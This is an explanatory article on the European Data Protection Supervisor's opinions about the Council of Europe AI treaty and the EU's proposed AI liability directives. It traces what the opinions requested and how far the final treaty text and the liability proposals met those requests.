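# The European Data Protection Supervisor's opinions on the Council of Europe AI treaty and on AI liability

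## What are the two opinions, and what force do they have?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the European Union's data protection authority. It supervises how EU institutions handle personal data and advises EU lawmakers. Two of its opinions address how the law should protect people affected by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) concerns the EU's instructions for negotiating an AI treaty at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. *Opinion 42/2023 on the Proposals for two Directives on AI liability rules* (2023) concerns two draft EU laws on compensation for harm, the AI Liability Directive and a revised Product Liability Directive.

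Both opinions draw on the earlier *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). In it, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, commented in June 2021 on the proposed AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The EDPS had already asked there for much of what it asked for later.

The opinions are not binding. The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026, but as of October 2026 the treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force. The Product Liability Directive became law, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025.

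| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 18 June 2021 | The EDPB and EDPS adopt Joint Opinion 5/2021 |
| 30 June 2022 | The Council of Europe orders work on a binding AI treaty |
| 18 August 2022 | The Commission seeks a mandate to negotiate the treaty and consults the EDPS |
| 28 September 2022 | The Commission proposes the two liability directives |
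| 13 October 2022 | The EDPS issues Opinion 20/2022 |
| 21 November 2022 | The EU's governments authorise the treaty negotiations |
| 11 October 2023 | The EDPS issues Opinion 42/2023 |

### A supervisor with two jobs

The EDPS is both an office and the person who heads it. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the ministers of the 27 national governments) jointly appoint the Supervisor for a five-year term from a list that the Commission draws up. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who took the post in December 2019, signed both opinions. The Supervisor may not take instructions from anyone, and only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can dismiss them. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018) sets these rules and is also the legal basis for both of the office's jobs.

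The EDPS has real power over the EU's own institutions, offices and agencies. It can demand information from them, enter their premises, order them to change how they process personal data or to stop, and fine them if they disobey. The fines are small (at most €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year, even in the higher of two tiers), but the orders are binding. The EDPS has no comparable power over lawmakers. Although it can order the Commission to stop processing personal data, it can only make recommendations when the Commission drafts a law.

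According to the EDPS's *Opinions* page, an opinion is meant to flag the main data protection concerns to Parliament, Council and Commission and make recommendations. The EDPS issues opinions routinely. It restarts the numbering each year, had reached number 42 by October 2023, and in 2026 has issued opinions on capital markets and the tracking of EU spending. Article 42 of the regulation, which governs consultation on new laws, does not require anyone to follow the advice or give reasons for rejecting it.

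In a policy paper on its advisory role, written under an earlier version of the regulation, the EDPS (2014) accepted that EU lawmakers are free to make political choices. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, limits that freedom, and the Court of Justice decides where the limits lie. An opinion therefore probably carries most weight when it amounts to a warning that the Court might strike a law down. The treaty opinion contains some arguments of this kind about uses of AI that the EDPS thought incompatible with human dignity, but the liability opinion is almost entirely policy advice.

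The practical influence of such advice is hard to establish. An EDPS representative, Cervera, told the news site PYMNTS that the office's advice is not binding but influences members of Parliament and the Commission, and often affects the outcome of their negotiations. This claim deserves some skepticism because the office is assessing its own influence.

### One opinion required, one volunteered

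Under Article 42(1), the Commission must consult the EDPS after adopting a legislative proposal, or a recommendation to the Council about an international agreement, if the text affects people's rights in the processing of their personal data. The EDPS then has up to eight weeks to reply. It took the full eight weeks for the treaty. The Commission consulted it on 18 August 2022, and the opinion is dated 13 October.

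National officials in the Council began discussing the Commission's draft on 8 September, before the EDPS issued its opinion on 13 October. On 7 October the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, circulated two compromise versions in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), with a footnote that kept a place for the EDPS's opinion "once available". The officials were due to state their preference between the two versions on the day of the opinion. They finished the text two weeks later, so the advice could still have had an effect. But the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), a note of 11 November, gives only the written comments of national delegations as the basis for the final compromise. The ministers then adopted the Council of the European Union's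 *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) and recorded in its preamble that the EDPS had delivered an opinion, and Article 42 did not require them to do more.

For the liability proposals, the EDPS relied on Article 57(1)(g), which lets it advise EU institutions on its own initiative. The opinion's preamble still cites Article 42(1), perhaps a leftover from a template, since the EDPS calls the opinion "own-initiative" in the body. The eight-week limit does not apply to such advice, and the EDPS issued the opinion a year and two weeks after the Commission published the proposals. In its 2014 paper, the EDPS said that it gives unrequested advice when a matter is of significant importance for data protection.

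The EDPS gave no reason in the opinion for the timing or the lack of a formal consultation. One plausible explanation is that the two drafts were about evidence and compensation and hardly touched the processing of personal data, which is the condition for compulsory consultation. The EDPS confined its opinion to provisions "relevant from a data protection perspective", but only one of its seven recommendations concerns data protection law as such. A data protection authority has no special standing on who should have to prove what in a damages suit, and that made the advice easier to treat as optional.

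### The treaty, and who speaks for the EU

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, including all 27 EU members, and is separate from the Council of the EU. It draws up treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, but unlike the EU it does not legislate for its members. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. It began looking into an AI treaty in 2019. In June 2022 its Committee of Ministers, on which the member governments sit, told the negotiators to proceed quickly with a binding instrument "focused on general common principles" and open to states outside the organisation.

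A treaty built that way is a framework convention. The parties commit themselves to principles and broad obligations, which each carries out through its own existing or new laws. The convention affects companies and citizens mainly through those laws, whereas an EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly, in the same words, in every member state. The text that negotiators completed in May 2024 fits this description, and the Council of the European Union later summarised it as general principles and obligations for the parties to observe.

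Before the EU can negotiate a treaty, the Commission has to recommend it and the Council has to agree. The Council may also give the negotiator instructions, called negotiating directives. The Commission drafted 24 of them in an annex to its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Each sets out something "the Union should aim to achieve". For example, the treaty should be compatible with the proposed AI Act (directive 6) and should allow the EU to join (directive 24).

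The EDPS had been asked to comment on these instructions, but the Council could ignore its suggestions. Even if the Council adopted them, the other negotiating states could still refuse what the EU wanted, and each party would then decide how to put the result into practice.

The Commission wanted to negotiate for the whole EU because it thought the EU alone had the right to conclude this treaty. Its recommendation starts from Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives the EU exclusive competence over an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". According to the Court of Justice, it is enough that EU law already covers most of the area, and foreseeable law counts as well as law in force. The inclusion of foreseeable law was essential to the argument because the AI Act was still only a proposal in 2022. The Commission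 saw "a very significant overlap" between that proposal and the first draft of the treaty, and wanted to negotiate without undermining the uniformity of EU rules. It also asked for a disconnection clause, which would let EU states keep applying EU law among themselves.

The governments accepted the argument about overlap but narrowed the mandate, authorising the Commission to negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence. They also recorded that national security remains the sole responsibility of each state, which mattered because the first draft of the treaty covered national security and the proposed AI Act did not. In a statement that the Council of the European Union circulated with the decision, the Commission called the limit to exclusive competence "legally incorrect" and added that the entire treaty might fall within that competence anyway.

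The EDPS did not take a side in this dispute. It reported the Commission's claim, supported opening negotiations, and agreed that the treaty should be consistent with the AI Act. But it wanted the treaty to include protections that the proposed Act lacked.

### Liability with and without fault

The two liability proposals came out while the EDPS was still due to reply on the treaty. Their official numbers are COM(2022) 495 for the Product Liability Directive and COM(2022) 496 for the AI Liability Directive. (Anyone who looks them up from the footnotes of Opinion 42/2023 will find the wrong one, because the EDPS swapped the numbers.)

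Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her ankle. Under product liability, she has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer then owes her compensation even if it was careful, which is why lawyers call this no-fault liability. Under fault-based liability, she gets compensation only if she shows that somebody, perhaps the firm operating the robot, acted wrongly or carelessly and that this caused the injury.

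No-fault liability spares the victim from having to prove fault, but it covers fewer kinds of harm. As the EDPS summarised the proposal, the Product Liability Directive would allow compensation for material losses from death, personal injury, damage to property, and loss or corruption of data. Someone wrongly refused home insurance by an algorithm has suffered none of these and would have to rely on other law, often the national rules on fault, which differ between member states. The AI Liability Directive would have left those national rules in place and made certain facts easier to prove when an AI system was involved.

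The EDPS agreed with the Commission that such help was necessary. AI systems can be opaque and complex, and some keep changing after they enter use, so a victim may be unable to find out who is responsible, or unable to afford to. The EDPS also expected AI systems to produce discriminatory or arbitrary decisions even where the companies behind them appeared to have met their duties under the AI Act. A claimant might then understand what happened but have no fault to prove.

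### The "blind spot"

The opinions on the human rights treaty and on compensation rules share a complaint that the EDPS first made about the AI Act. The Commission had modelled its proposal largely on product safety law, with duties for "providers", who develop AI systems, and "users", who operate them. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI is a user. The applicant is neither, and had almost no place in the text. The EDPB and EDPS called the absence of any reference to the affected individual "a blind spot in the Proposal", and urged lawmakers to add rights and remedies for people subject to AI systems.

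"Any reference" was a slight overstatement. According to the European Commission, the proposal would have required that people be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or exposed to emotion recognition. But the criticism still holds, because being told is not the same as being able to complain or sue.

Affected people already had rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the AI Act was meant to leave untouched. Pointing this out would have been a better reply, but an incomplete one, because the GDPR applies only where somebody processes personal data. It does not help people affected by AI systems that process none. The EDPB and EDPS had pointed out that the AI Act would also cover such systems, and that they can still affect people's fundamental rights.

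By October 2022 the criticism had some support in the European Parliament, where the two members leading work on the AI Act had proposed a right to complain and a right to a judicial remedy. The first draft of the treaty went further in one respect by defining the "AI subject", the person affected by an AI system. The EDPS welcomed the term and gave as examples workers under AI management systems, loan applicants and asylum seekers at a border. It called the treaty an important opportunity to complement the AI Act by strengthening the protection of such people. A year later, in the liability opinion, the EDPS cited the same paragraph of the 2021 text and set out to assess how far the two directives would let people harmed by AI obtain a remedy in practice.

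## What did the EDPS ask of the treaty, and what did it get?

In *Opinion 20/2022* (2022), the EDPS mainly objected to the priorities in the Commission's draft instructions for the negotiators. Both the general aims (directive 5) and the aims on substance (directive 11) put compatibility with "EU single market law" first and mentioned fundamental rights later. The EDPS thought this order matched the AI Act, which is partly a market law, but the Council of Europe has a much broader remit, covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

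It therefore asked for human rights to be given more prominence, and for the word "including" to be deleted from both directives. It objected to the word because the Commission had written of single market law "and other areas of EU law, including" general principles and fundamental rights, as if those rights were a branch of ordinary legislation, when they rank above it.

The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius puts rights first. Under Article 1, it aims to make activities involving AI systems "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the treaty does not expressly regulate the market aspects of AI. The EDPS deserves little credit for this, because the Committee of Ministers had set the direction of the negotiations before the EU had a mandate. The EDPS's more specific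 requests are a better test of its influence. Its opinion ends with eleven numbered recommendations, and the body contains a few more requests.

### Public and private actors

The first draft of the treaty covered both public bodies and private companies. The EDPS welcomed this and wanted the same approach for both unless EU law justified a difference. It also asked that the draft's additional measures for the public sector extend to private companies providing public or essential services.

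The EDPS followed the negotiations as part of the Commission-led EU delegation and issued written comments in April and August 2023. On 11 March 2024, the first day of the final negotiating session, the EDPS (2024) published a statement warning against a treaty that covered only public authorities and those acting for them. It argued that this limit would contradict the Committee of Ministers' order for an instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one that applies across sectors.

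Article 3(1) is a compromise. Under point (a), each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that runs a public service under contract. Under point (b), each party must also "address risks and impacts" from all other private actors, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary and need not involve new legislation. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

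*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, shows three such declarations. The EU and Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU through the AI Act. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. If a private bank's scoring system unfairly turned down a loan applicant, Norway, once bound by the treaty, would have to offer that person the treaty's safeguards, whereas Ukraine might be able to rely on a code of conduct for banks.

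The EDPS thus avoided the outcome it had warned against but did not get equal treatment. It was not alone in wanting more. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". It called on all member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify, according to the CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. (The CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is an advocacy group that had campaigned for the same thing.)

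### Red lines

The Commission's explanatory memorandum mentioned AI systems posing "unacceptable" risks, but its directives did not. The EDPS "strongly" recommended that the treaty prohibit such systems and that the directives give an indicative list. It had six kinds in mind:

- social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits), whether by public authorities or by companies
- automated recognition of people in public places, by face, gait, voice or any other biometric or behavioural signal
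- systems that use biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds on which EU law forbids discrimination
- systems that lack proven scientific validity or conflict directly with the EU's essential values, such as the polygraph
- systems with which police predict whether somebody will offend or reoffend
- systems that infer people's emotions, except for well-specified health or research purposes

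All six come from Joint Opinion 5/2021. The EDPS argued that such practices would fail the necessity and proportionality tests that European courts apply to interference with rights, and might even affect the essence of human dignity.

The treaty bans none of them. Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" where it considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, each party decides for itself what is incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or something milder. A government has probably met its duty under this article if it reviews crime prediction by its police, finds it acceptable and continues to use it.

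In its March 2024 statement, the EDPS was "deeply concerned" by the absence of red lines and said the draft lacked even criteria or examples to guide governments. Red lines had very broad support in the committee that did the preparatory work. The EDPS also cited as a precedent the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine and its protocol against human cloning. That precedent suggests that states could still add red lines to the AI treaty through a separate protocol. They agreed the biomedicine convention first and banned cloning later in this way, and the AI treaty's preamble likewise allows for further instruments on specific issues.

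The EDPS's request for bans was hard to reconcile with its support for the Commission's aim of keeping the treaty consistent with the proposed AI Act. That proposal would have let police use live facial recognition in public in certain cases, so a negotiator who followed the EDPS would have had to ask other states for a ban that the EU had not adopted itself. The EDPS did not resolve this difficulty, but presumably it hoped that the Act would change too, since it had asked for the same bans there.

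### Safeguards for affected people

The first draft of the treaty gave "AI subjects" procedural safeguards and rights whatever the system's risk level. The EDPS asked the Council to make such safeguards a negotiating aim, together with minimum requirements on transparency, explainability and auditability. In support, it cited *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers, in which the Court of Justice reasoned that people may lose their right to an effective remedy if nobody can find out why an opaque program flagged them.

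The final treaty does not use the term "AI subject", but it keeps much of its substance. Article 14 requires parties to take measures to give affected people, where appropriate, enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed. People must also have an effective way to complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural guarantees and requires parties to try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The right to complain is probably the EDPS's clearest success, since it had pointed out that the proposed AI Act lacked one.

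However, the duty to provide information and the procedural guarantees no longer cover every system. They apply only to systems that significantly affect human rights, and under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, each party decides which systems those are. Article 14 also requires remedies only to the extent that a party's other international obligations already require them.

Of the three technical requirements, only transparency is in the treaty itself (Article 8). The explanatory report treats explainability as an aspect of transparency and gives the example of listing the factors a system takes into account, "subject to technical feasibility". It mentions audits as one possible form of oversight. But the report is guidance, not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

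The EDPS also objected to directive 20, under which the treaty was to take account of the interests of police and courts. It wanted a matching directive on the interests of people subject to their AI systems, covering privacy, the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial. The treaty has no specific provision on balancing these interests. Ordinary policing falls within the treaty's scope, but under Article 3(2) a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security.

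### Data protection

The EDPS found no directive that clearly tied the treaty to existing data protection law. Directive 16 only called for rules that would "avoid overlaps" with other data protection conventions. The EDPS wanted an explicit commitment to consistency. It listed this among the four main recommendations in its summary but omitted it from the eleven at the end.

The EDPS largely got what it wanted on data protection. Article 11 requires parties to protect privacy and personal data, including through laws and standards that already apply. Article 21 adds that nothing in the treaty limits people's rights under other laws or agreements, which include the GDPR.

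The EDPS had less success with data protection by design and by default, which means building safeguards into a system from the start and setting it to use no more personal data than it needs. The EDPS wanted the treaty to promote this at every stage of a system's life, but the treaty does not mention it, and Article 11 does not require any particular regulatory measures, according to the explanatory report. The omission matters little inside the EU, where the GDPR already imposes the duty, but more elsewhere. Stoyanova (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the AI treaty also has no counterpart to Article 9 of Convention 108+ (the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty), which gives individuals specific rights over the processing of their data.

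### Assessment and supervision

The EDPS wanted the treaty to include a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, with "clear, concrete and objective criteria". The first draft had provided for such a method in an appendix. Article 16 of the final treaty obliges parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, but the treaty has no appendix. The explanatory report does mention developing a methodology "with concrete and objective criteria", which may reflect the EDPS's presence in the EU delegation.

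The Council of Europe's AI committee separately adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Its users analyse the context and its risks, consult those affected, assess the impacts and draw up a plan to reduce them. This is close to what the EDPS had asked for, but HUDERIA is not binding, and parties may choose another approach.

The EDPS also asked for attention to risks that affect groups or society as a whole, such as discrimination against a group or a chilling effect on political expression in public places. Article 16 partly meets this request because it covers risks to democracy and the rule of law as well as to human rights.

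The EDPS wanted an outside body, rather than the developer, to check that high-risk systems comply before use and again after any significant change. The treaty requires testing before first use and after significant modification, but only "where appropriate", and does not say who should do it. The explanatory report notes that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. The EDPS also wanted the directives to define the legal effect of certificates and to limit technical standards to spelling out duties that the law already imposes, but the treaty settles neither matter.

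The EDPS got only part of what it asked for on supervision. Article 26 requires oversight bodies to act independently and have the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". The EDPS had asked for more specific powers, including access to documents, databases, algorithms and source code. The explanatory report also allows oversight from within a government department if it is independent enough in practice. The EDPS's last recommendation was cross-border cooperation between authorities. Article 25 requires the parties to cooperate and exchange information, but creates no specific procedure for their supervisors.

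### What reached the EU's mandate

It is hard to tell how many of these requests the EU's governments took up in November 2022, because the Council of the European Union's published decision does not include the addendum containing the negotiating directives.

The nearest public text is the Czech compromise draft of 7 October from the Council of the European Union. Neither of its two versions has a directive on bans, on safeguards for affected people or on data protection by design. But directive 7 opens with human rights, and directive 17 recognises a role for "independent third parties involved in compliance checks". Both resemble requests the EDPS made, but the draft predates the opinion, so it cannot be a response to it.

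The published decision by which the EU joined the treaty, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), offers a hint about the dispute over market and rights. Its legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the single market. The AI Act rests on both that article and Article 16, which concerns data protection. The Council left out Article 16 in this decision, as it had in 2022. This is weak evidence, since a legal basis mainly settles who may act and how, but it does not suggest that the EDPS's objection had much effect.

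### Is the text too general?

In March 2024 the EDPS warned that the treaty could be "a missed opportunity". It accepted that the treaty would not apply directly and that national legal systems need some leeway. But it thought that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply the treaty differently, undermining legal certainty and the aim of a level playing field. According to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions objected at the same session to the draft's content and to how the committee had examined it. The committee took note and approved the text.

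The treaty's generality was deliberate. According to Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, a 2020 feasibility study proposed a framework convention as one option, arguing that detailed duties might be premature, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and that states would be more willing to join a framework. Their willingness mattered a great deal because eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the talks, including the United States, Japan and Canada. These eleven are not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and do not share the EU's data protection law.

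Stoyanova finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection during drafting, but she does not think that abstract wording necessarily weakens duties. The treaty requires consistency with human rights law, so terms such as transparency and accountability can take on more specific meaning as that law develops. But according to the explanatory report, no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations, so the treaty may add little where a state's existing obligations are limited.

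The EDPS's criticism seems strongest against the clauses that let each party decide whether a duty applies, such as those on bans, private actors and the threshold for safeguards. Courts can give meaning to a broad word over time, but they can do much less when the treaty leaves the decision to the government. So far, the flexibility has brought signatures but no ratifications from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

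### One ratification out of five

The EU signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

A copy of the Treaty Database from October 2026 shows 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Under Article 30, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. For example, if the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. It cannot have taken effect in 2025, as some have claimed, because nobody had ratified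 it by then.

The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, since it is not a member of the Council of Europe. EU member states cannot count towards either number for now, because the Council of the European Union decided that only the EU should become a party, on the ground that the treaty falls within the EU's exclusive competence. The three must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

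The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join as well. This fallback would probably come too late to help, because the Conference will settle its voting rules only after the treaty has entered into force. It will do so by consensus, so any other party could block the EU's request.

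### What the treaty adds inside the EU

Formally, ratification changes little inside the EU, because under the Council's 2026 decision the EU implements the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. In the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), the two members who prepared the vote described the treaty as an "international baseline" and EU law as the higher standard. They noted, for example, that the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, while the treaty has no explicit requirement of this kind. In their view, ratification would anchor the AI Act in a binding international framework and help the EU promote its approach abroad.

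But part of that higher standard does not apply yet. EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties include human oversight and the fundamental rights impact assessment required of certain public bodies and providers of public services. The European Parliament's report had called that assessment a "particularly important bridge" between the Act and the treaty.

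The treaty has no transition period. If it entered into force before December 2027, the EU would owe the other parties safeguards that the AI Act, its main implementing law, did not yet fully require. The EU would have to rely on the GDPR, its anti-discrimination laws and the parts of the AI Act that already apply, such as the bans.

This is also where the treaty could be most useful. EU lawmakers can delay or weaken the AI Act by amending it, as the postponement shows. A treaty that binds the EU ranks above its ordinary legislation, so lawmakers could not go below the treaty's minimum without breaking an international commitment. But the minimum is low and enforcement is weak. The treaty has no court, and parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, within two years of joining, on what it has done about AI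 in the public and private sectors.

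## What did the EDPS ask for people harmed by AI?

The treaty obliges governments to provide remedies but sets few rules for how court cases should run. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered what a person harmed by an AI system has to prove and how they can get the evidence. It was meant to give them the same level of protection as people harmed in ways that don't involve AI. The EDPS supported this aim but thought the Commission's text would often fail to achieve it, and made seven recommendations. The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

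### How the two tools would have worked

In a fault-based case involving AI, a claimant has to prove that the defendant did something wrong, that this led the system to produce a certain output (or fail to produce one), and that the output or failure caused the damage. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have helped claimants find evidence of fault (Article 3) and connect the fault to the output (Article 4).

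Article 3 covered only high-risk AI systems. Somebody who suspected such a system of harming her would have gone through these steps:

1. She asks the company that developed or used the system for evidence about it.
2. If the company refuses, she can ask a court to order disclosure, even before she sues. She has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
3. The court can order the company to hand over evidence that it holds, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets.
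4. If she has sued the company and it disobeys an order, the court presumes that it breached the relevant duty of care. The company can still rebut this.

The legal scholar Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, gives an example of the problem behind Article 4. A bank's face recognition software mistakes a customer for a robber, and the bank freezes her accounts. Only a quarter of the images in the training data showed women. Even if the customer finds this out, she can hardly prove that it caused her misidentification, because software trained on balanced data makes mistakes too. Under Article 4, a court would have presumed the link between the fault and the output on three conditions:

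- The claimant has proved the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it under Article 3. The fault must be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- It is reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output.
- The claimant has proved that the output caused the damage.

For example, a company's failure to register its system with an authority would not have been enough, because it is unlikely to affect what the system does. The defendant could also rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

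For a high-risk system, the presumption applied unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For any other system, it applied only if the court considered proving the link "excessively difficult" for the claimant.

### A refused insurance policy

As an example of a system that can do significant harm without being high-risk, the EDPS gave one that decides who can get home insurance. BEUC's *Proposal for an AI Liability Directive* (2023) has a similar case, in which an insurer's system refuses somebody a policy because of biased or incorrect data. (BEUC is the European Consumer Organisation.)

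Suppose an insurer carelessly leaves an outdated flood map in its AI system, and the system refuses to cover a house that is no longer at risk. The owner has to buy a more expensive policy elsewhere and sues the insurer for the difference. National law would decide whether she can recover a purely financial loss, since the directive would not have changed which kinds of damage count. The table shows what she would have had to do if national law allowed her claim. The last column assumes that an employee approved the refusal and that the court therefore applied recital 15, a passage in the preamble that limits the directive's scope.

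| Step | Commission's proposal | EDPS's version | Commission's proposal, with an employee's sign-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get evidence about the system | No help from Article 3 | A court can order the insurer to disclose and explain it | No help from Article 3 |
| Show that the insurer was careless | She proves it | She proves it, unless the insurer disobeys the order | She proves it |
| Link the carelessness to the refusal | The court presumes the link if it is likely and excessively difficult to prove | The court presumes the link if it is likely | She proves it |
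| Link the refusal to her loss | She proves it | She proves it | She proves it |

The limit on Article 3 would have prevented the owner from using it to find out about the map. It would also have prevented the court from presuming fault, because that presumption depended on the insurer disobeying an order under Article 3, and no court could have made one.

The EDPS wanted both tools to apply to all AI systems. It argued that a system that poses less risk to society may still do an individual significant harm, and may be just as opaque as a high-risk one. The directive was meant to put victims of AI on a par with other victims, so the EDPS saw little sense in treating some victims of AI worse than others. It also thought the "excessively difficult" test wrongly implied that such difficulty would be exceptional.

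The Commission set the limit because the proposed AI Act required detailed documentation and logs only for high-risk systems, and it did not want liability law to push everyone else into keeping them. The EDPS did not address this reason. Hacker partly answered it by pointing out that the proposed Product Liability Directive already let courts order disclosure about AI systems of any risk level, so exempting developers of lower-risk systems here would achieve little. That argument is weaker for a company like the insurer, which may only use the software. In any case, a court could order a company to disclose only what it had, so the owner might have won her order and received very little.

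Hacker called the limit the biggest problem with the disclosure procedure, but favoured adding only particular systems, such as self-driving cars and emotion recognition, a narrower solution than the EDPS's.

The documents would also have been of little use to the owner if nobody on her side could understand them. The EDPS expected companies to disclose the technical documentation and logs that they keep under the AI Act, which might make sense only to a few experts. It therefore wanted them to add "generally understandable" explanations, modelled on a duty in the proposed AI Act to give users of high-risk systems comprehensible instructions. Hacker likewise noted that lawyers and judges would have to work with documents written for engineers and regulators, and that expert witnesses are expensive. Hacker's standard was a little more precise, requiring that a lawyer with experience in IT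 law be able to follow the information.

### When an employee signs off the refusal

The insurer's system might instead only recommend refusing the policy, leaving an employee to approve the refusal with a click. Under recital 15, the directive did not need to cover damage from a human assessment and decision if the AI system "only provided information or advice". The Commission reasoned that a claimant can trace such damage to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI.

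The EDPS was concerned that companies would get around the new rules by adding an employee who "rubber-stamps" what the system recommends. People tend to defer to automated recommendations, so this employee might not protect anyone. The EDPS also saw legal uncertainty, because the exclusion appeared in a non-binding recital but in no article of the proposal. It recommended deleting the recital's last two sentences, which set out the exclusion and the reasoning behind it.

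Under the original wording, the owner might have won by arguing that a click is not an "assessment". Even with the deletion, she might still have lost, because the directive would have covered only damage caused by an AI system's output, and the insurer could have argued that its employee caused the damage. An article stating that a purely formal sign-off makes no difference would have protected her better, but the EDPS did not ask for one.

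Hacker also considered recital 15 flawed, partly because it can be hard to prove that poor human oversight caused the damage when there are no standards for good oversight. He found a related gap in Article 4 that the EDPS did not mention. Suppose the insurer's fault was failing to have anyone check refusals properly, rather than using the old map. The presumption would connect this fault to the system's output, but the checking comes after the output, so the insurer could easily rebut the presumption by pointing out that the system would have recommended a refusal anyway. Hacker proposed presuming instead that the lack of oversight caused the damage itself.

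### Who should have to prove fault?

Even with broader tools, the owner would still have had to prove that the insurer was careless. Article 4 presumed only the causal link between the fault and the AI system's output, and only after she had proved the fault. The only exception was for a defendant that disobeyed a disclosure order, which a well-advised company would avoid. The EDPS invited lawmakers to consider whether additional measures to ease the burden of proof would be "fairer and more balanced".

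The EDPS did not say which measures it wanted, but it discussed at some length reversing the burden of proof, so that the insurer would have to show that it had been careful. The European Parliament had already asked for this in its 2020 resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, which passed by 626 votes to 25. Under Parliament's proposal, the operator of an AI system would by default be liable for harm the system caused unless the operator could prove that it was not at fault. For certain AI technologies, Parliament wanted operators to be liable even without fault.

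Consumer groups argued that companies hold the evidence, so they should have to produce it. The groups had told the Commission that consumers should have to prove only the damage. When the proposals came out, BEUC's *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022) complained that consumers would be better protected if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit scoring system discriminated against them. The German consumer federation vzbv (2022) thought the burden of proof was so high that consumers would find it almost impossible to get compensation in practice. PEOPIL (2024), an organisation of personal injury lawyers, preferred strict (no-fault) liability for deaths and injuries, with a reversed burden of proof or presumptions as the alternative.

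BEUC's comparison is fair, because product liability would not have covered the discrimination. The European Commission warned in its impact assessment that, without new rules, companies could profit from AI while leaving victims to bear its costs.

Industry groups thought even the proposed presumptions went too far. BusinessEurope's *Product liability and AI liability directives* (2023) said the two proposals in effect made companies "guilty until proven innocent", and warned of "fishing expeditions" in which claimants use disclosure to look for a case. Eurochambres' *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023) welcomed some harmonisation but opposed disproportionate burdens on developers.

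BusinessEurope's phrase seems wrong as a description of the AI Liability Directive, because the claimant still had to prove fault unless the defendant defied a court. It would better describe the reversal that Parliament wanted. The Commission rejected that option because it feared that higher liability risks would hamper innovation and slow the uptake of AI, which is a more serious objection. An insurer turns down many applicants for good reasons, and under a reversed burden of proof, any of those applicants who could show a loss could make the insurer justify itself in court.

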